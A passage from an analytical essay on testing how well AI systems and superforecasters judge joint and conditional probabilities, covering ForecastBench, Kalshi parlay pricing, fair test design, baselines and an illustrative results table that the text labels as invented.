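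Misjudged correlations probably weren't the models' main problem either. The method behind the human scores ignores correlation and still beat the models easily. Ignoring correlation also adds little squared error. If two events each have a probability of 50% and a correlation of *r*, a forecaster who assumes independence gets each cell wrong by *r*/4, which adds *r*²/16 to the average Brier score. For a correlation of 0.4, that is 0.01. The models more likely went wrong in constructing the cells, for example by giving probabilities that didn't add up to 1. An organiser can check this without any human forecasters, by testing whether the product of a model's own separate forecasts scores better than its cells.

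By autumn 2025 the benchmark no longer included combination questions. Bastani and colleagues describe rounds of 500 questions, 250 from markets and 250 from data series, each about a single yes/no outcome. They give no reason for the change. They list quantiles, multiple-choice questions and full distributions among the things the benchmark leaves out, but not joint forecasts. The improvements that the Forecasting Research Institute scheduled for autumn 2026 include a new round with superforecasters, but not a return of combination questions.

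### Conditional questions

The Institute has also tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander reported in November 2026 that the systems tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because of "some kind of weird misunderstanding" of what a conditional is. He gives no scores, sample size or model names, so the size of the gap is unclear. His account fits the 2024 result and the finding by Paleka and colleagues that models' conditional forecasts often contradict their other answers.

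The experts consulted thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how the systems compare with the average smart person. The Institute is preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure of this comparison within a few months. The experts expect gradual improvement as models get more capable, not a sudden jump.

Several AI forecasting companies already offer conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which a group of AI models forecasts catastrophic risks every week, including how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The Institute justifies using AI models partly by their accuracy on ForecastBench, which no longer contains any joint questions. Until the new benchmark has results, that accuracy is weak evidence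 that the dashboard's conditional forecasts are reliable.

Asking for the cells of the joint probability table as well as the conditional probability can reveal a misunderstanding. Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 40% and gives A and B together 10%. Its probability for B given A should then be 25%. If it answers 10% to the conditional question, it has probably confused "B given A" with "A and B".

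### What combination contracts show

Exchanges seem a natural source of joint forecasts by people. Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on events, lets a customer combine several events, called legs, into a parlay, a contract that pays $1 if all of them happen. If the price is a fair probability, it is a forecast of the compound event. According to a Sportico report cited in *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on pricing such contracts, parlays grew from 3% to 22% of Kalshi's trading volume.

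Nechepurenko (2026), in *On-Demand Combinatorial Event Markets on Kalshi*, counted 7.6 million combinations created in one week of August 2026, with an average of 8.7 legs each. Kalshi creates them on request, so the count is a poor guide to how much information they contain. Only 35% had any trading volume or open positions when Nechepurenko collected the data. The combinations used 83,701 different legs, but many shared the same popular ones, so the effective number was about 720. The most popular leg appeared more than a million times, so a single result could make about one combination in seven worthless.

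Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, compared the price of each of 12,639 combinations with the product of its legs' prices. The sample covered 15 days of basketball, baseball and ice hockey, and every leg in a combination came from a different game. Moshrefi used only trades made 30 to 240 minutes before each leg's market closed, when single-game prices closely matched the frequency of wins.

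| Legs | Median price divided by the product of the legs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.22 |
| 11 | 1.31 |

The median rises steadily, though the last rows of the data, which cover the longest combinations, have fewer than 70 trades. Moshrefi attributes the excess to a markup on the combination itself, since the legs were accurately priced and different games have little effect on one another.

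Combinations priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time, and those at 40 cents about 30%. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because most combinations at those prices probably have only a few legs. With so few legs, the price equals the product of the leg prices, so the combinations should win about as often as their prices imply. Customers may be choosing legs that are slightly overpriced. The gap could also be chance, because all 12,639 trades depend on the few hundred games that three leagues play in 15 days.

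A more basic limitation, for judging how well people forecast dependence, is that Moshrefi deliberately left out combinations from a single game, where the legs are linked. Suppose a team has a 60% chance of winning and its star player has a 50% chance of scoring 25 points. If the two events were independent, a contract paying $1 if both happen would be worth 30 cents. A price of 38 cents would imply a correlation of 0.33, but only 0.24 if two cents of it were markup. An organiser would need a good estimate of the markup before inferring any dependence from the price.

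These prices are also not quite a crowd's forecast. Institutional market makers quote them on request, so each price reflects one firm's model and margin, adjusted by whether customers accept. Rana and Nadkarni (2026) argue in *ParlayMarket* that existing platforms either forbid joint trades or price them by ad hoc methods that ignore correlation. They propose an automated market maker that estimates the link between each pair of events from trading. Its expected loss grows at most with the square of the number of events, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Its prices settle on the best approximation that pairwise links allow, which can still be wrong for three or more events, such as the hospital planner's power, generator and road. The most traded contracts are about sport, so most risks have no joint price.

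### Designing a fair comparison

People and AI systems should answer the same questions on the same day, about events that haven't happened yet, because a backtest can leak the answers to a model. Both sides should see the market prices, or neither should. The people should work as they normally do, in teams and with time to discuss. The organiser also has to choose the AI entrants in advance, since the choice can greatly affect the result. Wilson reports that in the Metaculus summer season, the team of the ten best bots was 0.26 points behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind.

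ForecastBench paired questions from the same source, apparently without requiring any connection between them. A better test uses events that share a possible cause, such as a drought that could reduce both a harvest and a country's hydroelectric output. The organiser should choose the pairs before seeing any forecasts, and include some unrelated pairs to identify forecasters who assume that every pair is linked. Each forecaster then gives probabilities for all four combinations of outcomes at once, which avoids the contradictions that AI systems produce when they answer related questions separately.

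**Baselines.** Three simple forecasts show whether a forecaster's judgment of the links adds anything.

- *Independence.* Multiply the forecaster's own marginals.
- *Historical correlation.* Keep the forecaster's marginals, but take the link from past data. If the marginals are *p* and *q* and the historical odds ratio is *ψ* (not equal to 1), the probability of both events is [*S* − √(*S*² − 4*ψ*(*ψ* − 1)*pq*)]/[2(*ψ* − 1)], where *S* = 1 + (*p* + *q*)(*ψ* − 1). With the hospital's marginals of 0.10 and an odds ratio of 17, *S* is 4.2 and the answer is 0.05, as forecaster D said.
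- *Market price.* Where an exchange prices all four cells, divide each price by their total. Prices of 7, 6, 5 and 90 cents add up to 108, so the first cell becomes 6.5%.

The baselines use each forecaster's own marginals so that skill at forecasting the individual events isn't mistaken for skill at judging how they are related. If the human and AI marginals differ much in quality, the organiser can run a second round in which everyone gets the same marginals and supplies only the probability that both events happen.

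Suppose both events in a pair have a probability of 50% and a correlation of 0.4. By the formula used for the hospital, it takes about 175 independent pairs to show that a forecaster who knows the correlation beats one who assumes independence, or about 690 if the second forecaster states a correlation of 0.2. If the organiser uses 400 pairs, collects eight forecasts for each and gives each person 20 pairs, the test needs 160 superforecasters, four times as many as ForecastBench recruited.

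The organiser should subtract one side's log score from the other's on each pair and, as in a backtest, treat each scenario as one observation. Pairs that depend on the same drought belong to one scenario. Questions about AI progress do too, because the forecasts could all be wrong for the same reason. Alexander says top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

### A sample results table

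**All the figures in this table are invented.** They describe a comparison over 80 scenarios with five pairs each. Scores are average log scores per pair, and lower is better. The separate-events column shows the sum of the log scores for A and B, and the link column shows the dependence part of the joint score.

| Forecast | Separate events | Link | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.90 | −0.08 | 0.82 |
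| AI system | 0.90 | −0.02 | 0.88 |
| AI system's marginals, independence | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| AI system's marginals, historical odds ratio | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| Exchange prices, rescaled | 0.89 | −0.05 | 0.84 |
| **Superforecasters' lead over the AI system** | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 95% interval from 80 scenarios | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| 95% interval if all 400 pairs were independent | −0.03 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.11 |

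A leaderboard that scored only separate questions would show a tie here. The superforecasters are better at judging links, and because the marginals are equally good, the organiser can reasonably attribute that lead to the links. Their overall lead on the joint forecast would look significant if the 400 pairs were treated as independent, but it isn't significant once the interval accounts for the grouping of pairs into scenarios. The noise in the separate forecasts is enough to hide the lead.

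The AI system's joint forecasts score only slightly better than assuming the events are independent, and worse than combining its own marginals with the historical odds ratio. Someone who could afford only the AI system would do better to take its probability for each event and combine them using that ratio. This would recover half of the superforecasters' lead, provided the events are still linked as they were in the past.
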